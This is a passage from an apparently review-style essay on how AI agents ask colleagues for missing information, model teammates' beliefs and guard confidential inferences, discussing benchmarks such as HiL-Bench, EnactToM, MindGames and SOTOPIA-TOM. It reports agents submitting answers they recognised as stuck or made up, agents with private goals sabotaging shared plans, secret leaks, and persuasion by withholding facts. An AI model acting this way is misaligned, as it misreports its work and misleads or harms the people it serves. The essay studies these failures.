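Agents discover most of the gaps only after they start work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request and the tool. The request for pit stops looks complete until the agent searches the database and finds no definition of "quick".

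Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. Let Q be the questions the agent asked, Q_rel those that targeted a blocker, B the blockers in the task, and B_addr those that the agent's questions resolved:

Precision = |Q_rel| / |Q|

Recall = |B_addr| / |B|

Ask-F1 = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that asks one good question and guesses at the other blockers also scores badly, because its recall is low.

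The table shows how often models solved a task in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when they had to ask for it. The last three columns describe their questions.

| | All information given | Had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
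| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 90.7% to 39.3% on database tasks and from 69.1% to 9.4% on software tasks. These drops overstate how bad the models were at asking, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. If Opus 4.6 found each of four blockers independently 61% of the time, it would find all four in about 14% of attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time. That is close to its score on database tasks, where it asked about most of the blockers. On software tasks, no model in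 the table asked about even 40% of them. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so much about ordinary programming practice that they fill in missing information with a standard solution and don't notice it was missing.

### How the model families failed

Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed attempts by cause. The GPT models mostly failed because they formed a wrong belief early and kept working from it. In one task, the notes supplied with the database listed a column called "economic_resilience" as missing from the live version, but GPT-5.4 wrote a query that used it. GPT-5.4 asked fewer than two questions per task on average. Giving it a tool for asking questions hardly changed how it failed, since it seldom identified a need to ask.

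Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, more than any other model, but only about a third of them targeted a blocker. Many were too broad for the simulated colleague to answer.

Claude Opus 4.6 often explored at length without running the query it needed. It was also the only model that Trinh and colleagues saw state outright that a task was impossible. In *HiL-Bench*, a summary for Scale's blog, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) stress that in 45% of Claude's "alignment" failures (pursuing the wrong goal or making something up), it recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it comes from 20 failures on database tasks in runs where Claude had no way to ask. When Claude could ask, it still did this in 8 of 20 failures, which is more worrying, though the sample is very small.

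If these descriptions are right, the models needed to improve in different ways. GPT-5.4 needed to learn to notice gaps, and Gemini needed to ask more precise questions. Claude often noticed that something was wrong but needed to act on it.

### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end of a task, it earned additional points equal to the fraction of the blockers it had found. They trained separate versions on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks and tested them on 30 new tasks of each kind.

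Elfeki and colleagues report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks, and that the models solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved the questions asked in software tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it cannot resolve alone. The transfer makes it unlikely that the model only memorised what database requests tend to leave out. But both kinds of task have three to five blockers and the same simulated colleague, so the model may partly have learned how many questions to ask and how to phrase them for that colleague.

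The reward works much like the asking rule with a fixed threshold. In a task with four blockers, finding a new one adds 0.3 + 0.25 points, so asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding one. The reward gives a model no incentive to ask more readily when a mistake would do more harm, as a model weighing L would.

Newer models are far better at these tasks. GPT-5.5, which Trinh and colleagues added to their results, solved 32% of the software tasks, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4. In December 2026, Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, lists Meta's Muse Wonder at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon at 62.0%, each give or take four or five points. These scores appear to cover both kinds of task, with three attempts allowed, as in the paper. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on the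 leaderboard but 24% in the paper, so the test conditions have probably changed and scores from the two are not comparable. Within the leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 scores about twice as high as Opus 4.6.

The paper's conclusion that no leading model can judge when to ask is therefore out of date. When Claude Fable 5.2 has to ask for missing information, it does about as well as Opus 4.6 did with all the information, which was 80% averaged over the two kinds of task. Fable 5.2 may still miss a fair number of blockers. By the same rough calculation, a model that found each blocker about 79% of the time and made no other mistakes would score 77%. It is unclear how much having to ask lowers Fable 5.2's score without its own result under full information, which is probably higher than Opus 4.6's.

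### A colleague who answers from a list

In HiL-Bench, Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, plays the human and answers the agent's questions from a list. For each blocker, the list has a description, the answer and several ways of asking for it. If the agent's question matches an entry, Llama returns the stored answer. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". Measured against human annotators' judgements, Llama's had 97% precision and 91% recall.

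This colleague is stricter than a real one. It rejects broad questions and answers only one part of a question that covers two blockers. An open invitation to contribute, which worked well in TeamGym, would therefore get no useful answer here. It also never volunteers anything, whereas Bridget might mention payroll when the agent asks her something else about Friday. In other ways it is too easy to work with. It knows every answer, replies at once and never loses patience, unlike some of the simulated users in ToM-SWE, who quit if the agent asked too much.

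Ask-F1 can also penalise an agent for following the asking rule, because it counts every irrelevant question equally, whatever the agent stood to lose by not asking it. If a conflict would do 100 units of harm and a question does 10, a question with a 20% chance of revealing a conflict is well worth asking. An agent that asked only such questions until it had found every conflict would have a recall of 100% and a precision of about 20%. Its Ask-F1 would be about 33%, much lower than Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on database tasks.

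An agent could do very well on HiL-Bench without any model of the person it asks. There is only one person to ask, and the agent's instructions describe that person as knowledgeable and available. The agent has to notice that "quick" is undefined, but it need not consider what anyone knows or why they have not said it. In the migration story, the instruction has no undefined terms to notice. "Friday night" is clear, and the calendar shows it as free.

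Modeling a collaborator's beliefs may not matter much for getting a fact from them. If an agent asks Bridget what else writes to the finance tables on Friday, she will mention payroll even if the agent has never considered what she believes. A model of her is useful when the agent has to identify her among two hundred employees as the person to ask, or recognize that she needs to hear about the table locks before its question will make sense to her. It also helps the agent recognize when to stop asking because her reasons are confidential.

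### Asking and sharing

If asking a colleague for information takes less insight into them than telling them things, agents should find it easier. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (October 2025) provides some evidence. In its experiment, two players sit on opposite sides of a table and have to put objects into four bins. Each knows some of the rules, such as that the toy bear and another object belong in the same row, but not which rules the other knows. Each can reach only the bins on their own side and the middle of the table. On each turn, a player can move an object, share a rule or ask for one.

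The researchers trained small open models for four versions of the game, in which agents could ask and share, only ask, only share, or do neither. Agents that could only ask could still answer questions. The table shows results for Llama 3.1-8B, first paired with a copy of itself and then with people. In every case, a program screened the agents' moves and rejected any that broke the game's rules or conflicted with what the agent knew. Thirty people played 12 games each, three with each version, without being told which version they were playing.

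| The agent could | Success with a copy of itself | Success with a person | Average turns with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask and share | 89.3% | 92.2% | 19.0 |
| Only ask | 82.7% | 87.8% | 19.1 |
| Only share | 65.3% | 77.8% | 22.1 |
| Neither | 94.3% | 91.1% | 18.8 |

Agents that could only ask did better than agents that could only share, whether they worked with copies of themselves or with people. Before the researchers added the screening program, 79% of what the share-only agents told their partners was redundant, compared with less than 1% for agents that shared only in reply to a question. The paper suggests that useful sharing is harder to learn than asking, because an agent that shares has to work out what its partner already knows and what would still help, while an agent that asks only has to know what it lacks itself.

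The silent agents did as well as the ones that could both ask and share, but the comparison is not quite even, because the silent agents acted without writing out their reasoning first. When the researchers made them do so, their success rate with a copy of themselves fell to 54.3%. The result also roughly fits the asking rule. A wrong placement takes about one turn, and so does a question, so asking helps only if the answer prevents more than one wrong guess. With people, the silent agents made nearly twice as many failed placements per game as the agents that could ask and share (3.6 against 1.9), and still finished in about the same number of turns. The migration agent can't use trial and error in this way, because payroll would fail if it tried Friday before Saturday.

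A score that counts only finished games does not show how people experienced the agents. People found the silent agents the most confusing and the agents that could ask for and share information the least confusing. They also sent the silent agents about three messages per game, as many as they sent the others, although the silent agents never replied.

### An AI system that asks patients

AI systems have been asking useful questions on difficult medical cases for some time. In a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its system MAI-DxO and general physicians questioned simulated patients and ordered tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures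 were 80% and 47%.

Microsoft's diagnostic tool first chooses what to ask about the patient's history and examination, then orders tests and revises its hypotheses as results come in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version in detail. Each of the 304 cases opens with two or three sentences about the patient, such as a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever and low blood oxygen. A second language model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific question or test. If the file does not contain the finding, the model generates one that fits the rest of the case, so that a missing answer does not reveal that the questioner is on the wrong track.

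In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, and another picks the tests that would best tell them apart. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the last checks the others' work for consistency.

Most of the system's accuracy in the earlier study came from the underlying model. With only a short prompt, OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly, but its tests cost an average of $7,850 per patient. One version of MAI-DxO running on o3 diagnosed 79.9% correctly for about $2,400. Nori and colleagues remark that o3 alone did not seem to account for the value of information. It ordered tests that were reasonable given the diagnoses it was considering, rather than the tests that would reduce its uncertainty most for the money.

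In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO considered early on that the patient might have taken something in the hospital, and asked him about hand sanitiser. He admitted drinking it and a blood test confirmed this, at a total cost of $795. Like Bridget, the patient knew something he had not mentioned, and he revealed it when asked directly.

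Microsoft's choice of physicians and cases partly explains the models' lead over physicians. In the earlier study, the physicians were all generalists, who would normally refer such cases to specialists, and every patient turned out to be ill. But this does not explain why models gathered information so much better here than in the first HiL-Bench results.

### Being told that something is missing

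One possible explanation is that the diagnostic task made the need to ask obvious. The prompt told the diagnostic models to order enough tests and ask the patient enough questions. HiL-Bench agents also had instructions to consult the human about anything they could not resolve. But nobody could diagnose the man in Argentina from two sentences, while a HiL-Bench request seems complete, so the agent has to detect that information is missing before it can choose what to ask.

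*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding agents on HiL-Bench tasks, first with their normal settings and then with an extra tool for asking and guidance that made the need to ask explicit. One version of the guidance told the agent that it "MUST ask" and would fail otherwise, and forbade it to infer answers from the existing code. With this version, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 7% of tasks solved to 53%, and from 0.5 questions per attempt to 4.7. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, rose only from 3% of tasks solved to 12%, and its best result with any version was 15%.

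An instruction to ask can therefore help one agent a great deal and another only a little. It is unclear how much of Codex's gain came from the instruction itself, because the guidance also explained how to word a question and the extra tool may have been easier to use. Both agents still did much worse than agents with all the information. So did GPT-4.1 in HiddenBench, even after learning that its teammates' information differed from its own.

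Other differences between the tests probably also matter. Doctors follow a standard routine of taking a history, examining the patient and ordering tests, and language models have been trained on many accounts of it. No such routine would lead an agent to the definition of a "quick" pit stop. The scoring also differs, because a diagnostic model can miss several findings and still name the disease, while a HiL-Bench agent that misses one blocker fails the task. A fairer test of the explanation would tell half of the agents in HiL-Bench how many items were missing and change nothing else.

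The improvement on the leaderboard suggests that models can also learn to notice more gaps themselves. In the meantime, a company could put its migration agent closer to the doctor's position by telling it to treat every instruction as incomplete and giving it a routine to follow. A checklist based on past migrations would probably include "what else writes to these tables that night?", which Bridget could answer in a minute. The checklist would help less with conflicts unlike any in earlier migrations.

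## Acting on what a teammate knows

Suppose Bridget answers the question and the agent learns that payroll runs on Friday night. The agent might record the conflict and run the migration on Friday anyway, or move it to Saturday without telling the engineer who agreed to stand by on Friday. It could make either mistake even if it could correctly say, when asked, what Bridget knows and what the engineer doesn't.

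### Predicting a partner and responding to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, separate two abilities. Literal theory of mind, which FANToM tests, is the ability to predict what another agent will do, or the beliefs and wishes behind it. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt to the other agent by responding sensibly to its behaviour. Riemer and colleagues measure it by regret, the reward an agent loses by not responding to its partner as well as possible:

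Regret = Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is what the agent earned at step t, and r*ₜ is what the best response to this partner would have earned.

Their simplest test is Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that makes the same move in all 100 rounds. A win earns 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so an agent that plays at random has a regret of about 1 per round. Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly predicted 96.8% of its partner's moves, yet its regret was 0.97 per round. Playing the move that beats each predicted move would have cut its regret to about 0.05. Llama 3 70B did better, but even when the prompt told it the partner's next move, its regret was 0.24, compared with 0.08 for a simple program that had to learn everything from scratch.

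An agent can also act well without predicting its partner well. A small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of only 0.07, although it predicted 64% of its partner's moves. It could have learned that playing Paper keeps winning without considering what the partner would do next. When the partner reacted to the model's moves, the model's regret rose to 0.91.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the split between literal and functional theory of mind the "knowing-doing gap". These games are weak evidence that office agents have this gap, because the models are old, the partner has no private information, and counting the partner's past moves is enough to predict its next one.

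### Private facts in a shared house

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on tasks with private information. Its benchmark has 300 tasks, in which two or more agents (usually three) tidy and rearrange a simulated house. Each agent has private facts, such as which room it may not enter or which cabinet an object belongs in. Each can send only a few messages, and in 57% of the tasks it can write only to certain teammates. In half of the tasks, the agents also have private goals.

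Each task's formal goal combines physical conditions with statements about knowledge. For example, a bowl must be on a table, a cabinet must be open, and agent a must know that agent b knows where the bowl is, written K_a(K_b(p)). The knowledge operators are nested one level deep in 112 tasks, two in 79 and three in 109. A team solves a task if the physical conditions hold at the end. The knowledge statements are tested separately, with questions that the agents answer afterwards, such as what state a teammate thinks the fridge is in.

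Juneja and colleagues had a team attempt each task with all the private facts revealed to everyone, and rejected the task if the team failed. Without this check, 51% of the tasks their system generated were impossible even with full information. The check makes it more likely that later failures come from hidden facts rather than from trouble moving objects, but it does not show that every model they later tested could do the physical work.

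Each model attempted each task three times. The table shows how often each model solved a task in a single attempt and how often it answered the belief questions correctly.

| | Standard: acted | Standard: reported | Hard: acted | Hard: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
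| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |
| Average | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

On the hard set, no model solved any task in all three attempts, while the models answered 45.0% of the belief questions correctly on average. Juneja and colleagues emphasise this contrast, but it holds the tasks to a stricter standard, since the belief score is an average over single attempts. The fairer comparison uses the average task success rate over single attempts, which was 5.2%, still far below 45.0%.

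They then read through 40 failed attempts and judged that 37 were breakdowns in handling who knew what. They describe five types:

- In seven cases, an agent kept a crucial fact to itself for too long. One agent alone knew that a picture frame belonged in cabinet 43, but it spent 15 turns on other chores. By the time it sent the number, a teammate had guessed cabinet 40, and another had put the frame there.
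- In eight cases, an agent did something without making sure that the teammate who needed to know had heard about it. One opened a fridge and never mentioned it.
- Some agents with private goals sabotaged the shared plan, or gave their goals away so early that teammates could block them.
- In four cases, agents wasted scarce messages. One tried twice to reach a teammate it had no way of contacting, and between the two attempts it told the one it could reach something less important.
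- Some agents asked teammates to do the impossible, such as putting a bowl in a kitchen they could not enter.

The migration agent would make the second kind of mistake if it moved the date without telling the engineer. But these mistakes do not always explain why a task failed. The open fridge met the physical goal whether or not anyone was told, so the missing message cannot have made that task fail by itself. The third kind also includes behaviour that an office might welcome. In one task, two agents said in their first messages that their private goals required a closed fridge, while the shared goal required an open one. A manager would probably want to know about such a conflict at the start.

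The benchmark's private facts normally contain constraints but no instructions on how to coordinate. When Juneja and colleagues allowed instructions about whom to ask and whom to tell, the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. This result supports the diagnosis more directly, since it suggests that a good part of the difficulty was working out who needed to hear what.

### Whether models report better than they act

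Results on the standard set do not support Juneja and colleagues' conclusion that models can often state what their partners know but cannot reliably use it. The average scores for acting and reporting are almost equal, and both Gemini models scored higher on acting. Three models had missing runs, which counted as failures, but the averages for the other four are also close (27.9% for acting and 26.7% for reporting). The percentages are consistent with about 40 tasks per set, not the full 150, so even a 12-point gap for one model is uncertain.

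The hard set gives a different result partly because of how the researchers built it. A coding agent wrote the tasks after studying examples. Leading models had failed 90% of the examples used for the hard set, compared with 80% for the standard set. The system also accepted a task only if the model used for checking failed it when some facts were private and succeeded once they were revealed. This selects for tasks on which models act badly, but not for difficult belief questions, so some gap between the task and belief scores was to be expected. Models answered the belief questions more than twice as well on the hard set as on the standard set.

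The timing of the questions also matters, because the agent with the cabinet number needed to realise on the first turn that its teammates lacked it, and may have realised this only by the end. On the other hand, agents had to answer in a strict formal notation, so some answers may have been marked wrong only because they were badly formatted.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison. In one version of the task, a model received a list of goals, such as that Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room, she is in the cafeteria, and the laptop is in reception. The model could move objects and direct people to rooms, but it could not tell anyone anything. To reach these goals, it should bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. In the other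 version, the model read a story with the same outcome and answered questions about it.

The 600 tasks came from 120 sets of goals in five settings, such as a hotel and a military base. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| | Answered every question correctly | Succeeded by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
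| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| People | not tested | 54.8% |

Across all 600 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only model to beat the 40 human participants. Its advantage came entirely from tasks with false beliefs. When every belief was true, GPT-5 and the participants both succeeded just under 90% of the time. The participants had a visual version of the task, because people had done unexpectedly badly with text in a pilot, and each had first passed two practice tasks. GPT-5's success rate also varied more across settings than theirs did.

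Three of these models answered belief questions much better than they acted. GPT-5 showed no such gap, but it answered slightly fewer questions correctly than the others, so ranking the four models by that score would have put it last. Its answers were also a poor guide to its actions on the same task. On 62 tasks it passed only the question version, and on 74 it passed only the acting version.

### Finding out what the other party believes

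The models in that study did not have to work out which beliefs to produce, but an agent working with Bridget first has to discover what she knows and wants. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a persuasion game called MindGames.

A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, each of which affects three things, such as the speed of AI development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose, say, proposal A. The target doesn't know four of them and initially prefers C. If it learned all four, it would choose B. It will choose A only if it learns a particular two of the four without learning the other two. The target is a program that truthfully reports its knowledge and preferences when asked but never volunteers anything.

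A persuader that ignores the target will seldom win. If it reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating itself, its chance of success is:

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance that both useful ones then come up. The result peaks at about 7.5% when n is 6.

When persuaders had to find out what their target knew and wanted, the 124 human participants won 29% of their games, 11 percentage points more than OpenAI's o1-preview, whose score was not clearly above chance. When persuaders could see this information, o1-preview won 78% and people won 22%. The model could work out what to say once it had the information, but it seldom asked the questions needed to get it.

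Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, repeated the game with o3 and then replaced the program with people. These people played a role with assigned values in one version and used their own values in another.

| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 won | People won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Program | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
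| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| Person with own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts. It behaved similarly with the people who had assigned values, asking only 0.4 questions per game when their views were hidden, but this time it won half the games. Its lead over human persuaders in the two hidden conditions with human targets could be due to chance. The researchers discarded about half or more of the completed games because the targets' first choices did not fit their values, which left as few as 18 games in one condition.

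Human targets helped o3 in ways the program did not. Some volunteered what they wanted, for instance by asking which option would be best for the environment. A person might also switch to the persuader's preferred option when two options looked equally good, whereas the program kept its first choice. When the target's views were hidden, the facts that came up in o3's games with role-playing people would have changed the program's choice only 2% of the time.

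A helpful colleague can therefore make up for an agent that asks too little, but only by volunteering what she thinks is relevant. If Bridget does not know about the table locks, she will not mention payroll, just as the program did not. In MindGames, the persuader wins by leaving out facts that would lead the target to a different choice, which a good teammate should avoid doing. It is still useful here because it tests whether a model can discover what another party knows and wants.

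### What the agents had to work out

The tasks differ in how much the agent has to find out. Slater and colleagues' tasks specify which beliefs to produce, the characters go wherever the agent sends them, and people know only what they have seen, so the agent has to plan but doesn't have to find anything out. MindGames is similar when the target's views are revealed, and o3 does well in that version. When those views are hidden, the persuader has to ask about them first.

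In EnactToM, an agent has to notice for itself that a teammate lacks a fact, decide that the fact is worth one of its few messages, and send it before the teammate acts, while also doing its own chores. The physical goal may not include what the teammate needs to know.

GPT-5 and o3 were good at acting on beliefs that someone had described to them, so it is too simple to say that models can report beliefs but not act on them. The models tested were weaker at discovering what another party believed and at noticing, unprompted, what a teammate needed to hear. This conclusion is tentative, because no model took all three tests and none of the studies included the strongest models of December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2's much higher score on HiL-Bench suggests that models have at least become better at asking questions.

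Once Bridget has explained the problem, moving the date is the easier part for the migration agent. It is more likely to forget to tell the engineer, because nobody listed that as part of the job. A company could instruct the agent not to count the rescheduling as finished until the engineer has confirmed the new date.

### Inferences to keep quiet about

Bridget may also be silent on purpose, for example because Friday's payroll includes severance payments for unannounced redundancies. The agent might correctly infer the redundancies from an extra payroll run, a block of meetings booked by the legal team and a request for reports on notice periods.

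The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain why the agent should not announce this. The theory holds that whether passing on information is acceptable depends on the norms of the setting it came from. These norms cover whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which people share it. For example, a doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's illness but may not tell the patient's employer.

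Human resources gave payroll the names in confidence so that payroll could pay people correctly. If the agent writes "moved to avoid the redundancy payments" in the migration ticket, the engineers, perhaps including some who are about to lose their jobs, will learn about the redundancies. The agent's permission to read each clue does not include permission to publish what it concluded from them. Publishing it reveals the secret just as a leak would, even though the agent opened no forbidden file and repeated nothing it heard in confidence.

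A question can also reveal the secret. If the agent asks in a shared channel whether Friday is a problem because of redundancies, everyone there learns what it suspects. Asking Bridget privately is better but still awkward for her, because if she would say no when there was nothing to hide, "I can't discuss that" amounts to a yes. The agent's actions might give the secret away too, for instance if it left certain people off next month's rota.

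The agent can still move the migration to Saturday, because Bridget has asked it to avoid Friday and it can give that reason to anyone. A workable test is whether the agent would do the same thing, and could explain it openly, using only what people have told it for this purpose. But if the clues pointed to fraud rather than redundancies, the agent could properly tell the company's auditors, even if Bridget preferred otherwise, since checking the accounts is their job.

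Deliberate secrecy also makes the agent's inferences less reliable. Inverse planning works only if Bridget acts differently when redundancies are planned, so if she takes care to act the same either way, the agent can't tell from her behaviour whether they are. Even if the agent can tell that she is hiding something, it may not know what, because she might be just as discreet about a merger, a pay dispute or a colleague's illness. If these and redundancies were equally likely, an agent that settled on redundancies would be wrong three times out of four, and its note in the ticket could start a false rumour.

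### Sharing some facts and guarding others

An agent that never disclosed anything would keep every secret but be useless to its team. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores agents on both secrecy and usefulness. Its 160 workplace scenarios cover eight sectors, including healthcare, finance and defence, and each involves three to five agents that all run on the same model. In one scenario, a manager, a human resources officer and a finance officer plan redundancies, and the human resources officer must not reveal that a particular employee is on protected leave.

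Each fact an agent holds is labeled as one it may share with everyone, share only by private message, or must keep secret. The agents also have a guide to which role is likely to know about which subject. They can write to the whole group or to chosen members, for up to 60 turns.

A language model, GPT-5.2, read each transcript and judged four things:

- whether agents shared the facts they were free to share, with the right people and through the right channel
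- whether they asked the right teammate for what they lacked
- how soon they received the facts they needed
- how often they leaked secrets

The overall score, from 0 to 1, is a geometric mean of the four, so a complete failure on any one reduces it to 0.

YS and colleagues compared an ordinary prompt with three methods of helping the agent. The first was a privacy checklist, which had the agent review what it could share, which channel to use and whether its message would leak a secret. The second, a theory-of-mind coach, used an extra call to the same model before each turn to analyse what the other agents intended and believed and to point out privacy risks. The third kept a running record of what each teammate knew and wanted, and of which facts the agent had already shared or still needed.

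| | Ordinary prompt | Privacy checklist | Coach | Running record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: overall score | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5: leak rate | 8.1% | 3.8% | 5.5% | 7.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick: overall score | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick: leak rate | 24.3% | 17.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o: overall score | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o: leak rate | 9.2% | 8.8% | 1.9% | 2.7% |

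(The paper's abstract gives slightly different leak rates for GPT-4o and credits the coach with the score of 0.40, which belongs to the running record.)

Both theory-of-mind methods raised the overall score for all six models tested. Across all the models, at least one leak occurred in 30.9% of scenarios with the ordinary prompt and 12.8% with the coach. The coach reduced leaks without making agents say less. With it, GPT-4o's score for sharing permitted facts rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while its leaks fell.

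It is less clear whether thinking about other minds made the difference. Both methods also told the agent to check for leaks and gave the model an extra call to reason. The checklist is a partial control, because it included a leak check but no model of the other agents. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick leaked far less with the coach than with the checklist, which suggests that the coach gave them some benefit the checklist did not. But GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, leaked least with the checklist.

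Agents scored lowest on asking for information, between 0.13 and 0.32 for every model and method. YS and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of turning a broad goal into a precise question for the right person. The scoring probably exaggerates the weakness, because agents get no credit when a teammate volunteers a fact. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5 scored only 0.22 for asking but 0.98 for how soon it received what it needed, so its teammates had apparently told it much of this before it could ask. Agents exchanged most facts in the first four rounds and seldom followed up on what was still missing.

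The labels make this test easier than the situation in Bridget's office. The human resources agent is told in its instructions that the employee's leave is secret. An agent that has worked out the redundancies has no such label, because the people who could have written one did not expect it to know about them.

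## What an evaluation would have to show

A company that lets an agent schedule its migrations needs to know whether the agent's behaviour depends appropriately on what a particular colleague knows but has not said. A safe migration is weak evidence because the agent may avoid Fridays out of habit, message the whole company before every change, or have seen the same problem in training.

### Ruling out other explanations

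Each of these explanations calls for its own control.

| What else could explain the result | Control |
|---|---|
| The agent failed because it cannot do the task | Full-information condition: give it everything its teammates know |
| It succeeded without needing the unsaid fact | No-communication condition: let it contact nobody |
| It guessed luckily | Compare it with a simple guessing program, and repeat each task |
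| It asked everyone about everything | Charge it for each question |
| It had memorised the task | Generate new tasks |

The full-information and no-communication scores show how to read the score under ordinary conditions. Call the three scores S_full, S_none and S. The share of the gap that the agent closes by dealing with its colleagues is:

(S − S_none) / (S_full − S_none)

If an agent chooses a safe night 90% of the time with full information, 40% when it can contact nobody and 65% in ordinary conditions, it has closed half the gap between the no-contact and full-information scores. If it scored 85% without contacting anyone, the task would hardly depend on colleagues. HiddenBench applied both the full-information and no-contact conditions when selecting its tasks.

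A guessing program, like the one that beat most models in MT-PingEval's name-game, shows how often luck alone succeeds. Repeated runs, as in EnactToM, make lucky passes less likely. If one night in four is safe, a guesser will be right three times in a row in only 1 case out of 64. But the safe night has to change between runs, because otherwise an agent that always picks Saturday will pass every run if Saturday is the safe night.

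A penalty for each question avoids Ask-F1's bias against useful but uncertain questions and still discourages asking everyone. With the earlier penalties of 10 for a question and 100 for a failed payroll run, asking ten colleagues one question each carries the same total penalty as a failed run.

New tasks keep a test valid only until developers train models on them. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing open models, which stay fixed. For other models, researchers could generate the tasks on the day of the test and use them only once.

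An evaluation should not select tasks because models fail them. ExploreToM, which *Agentic Large Language Models* describes, generates stories about beliefs and searches for difficult ones. GPT-4o's accuracy on such stories fell to 9%, according to Sahin and colleagues. That result shows that the search finds weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often GPT-4o would fail on ordinary stories.

### Changing only what the person knows

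An agent could pass all these controls by being generally careful. It might write to Bridget before every database change because the finance team often objects. To find out whether its behaviour depends on her knowledge, researchers have to change what she knows and keep everything else the same.

Suppose the finance team decided on Tuesday to move payroll to Friday night. The agent can see the agenda, which lists "changes to this month's batch jobs", and the attendance record, but no minutes. In one episode, Bridget attended and her colleague Omar was on leave. In the matching episode, Omar attended and Bridget was on leave. Payroll runs on Friday in both, and everything the agent reads is identical except for the two names. It should write to whichever of them was there. A simple measure of this is:

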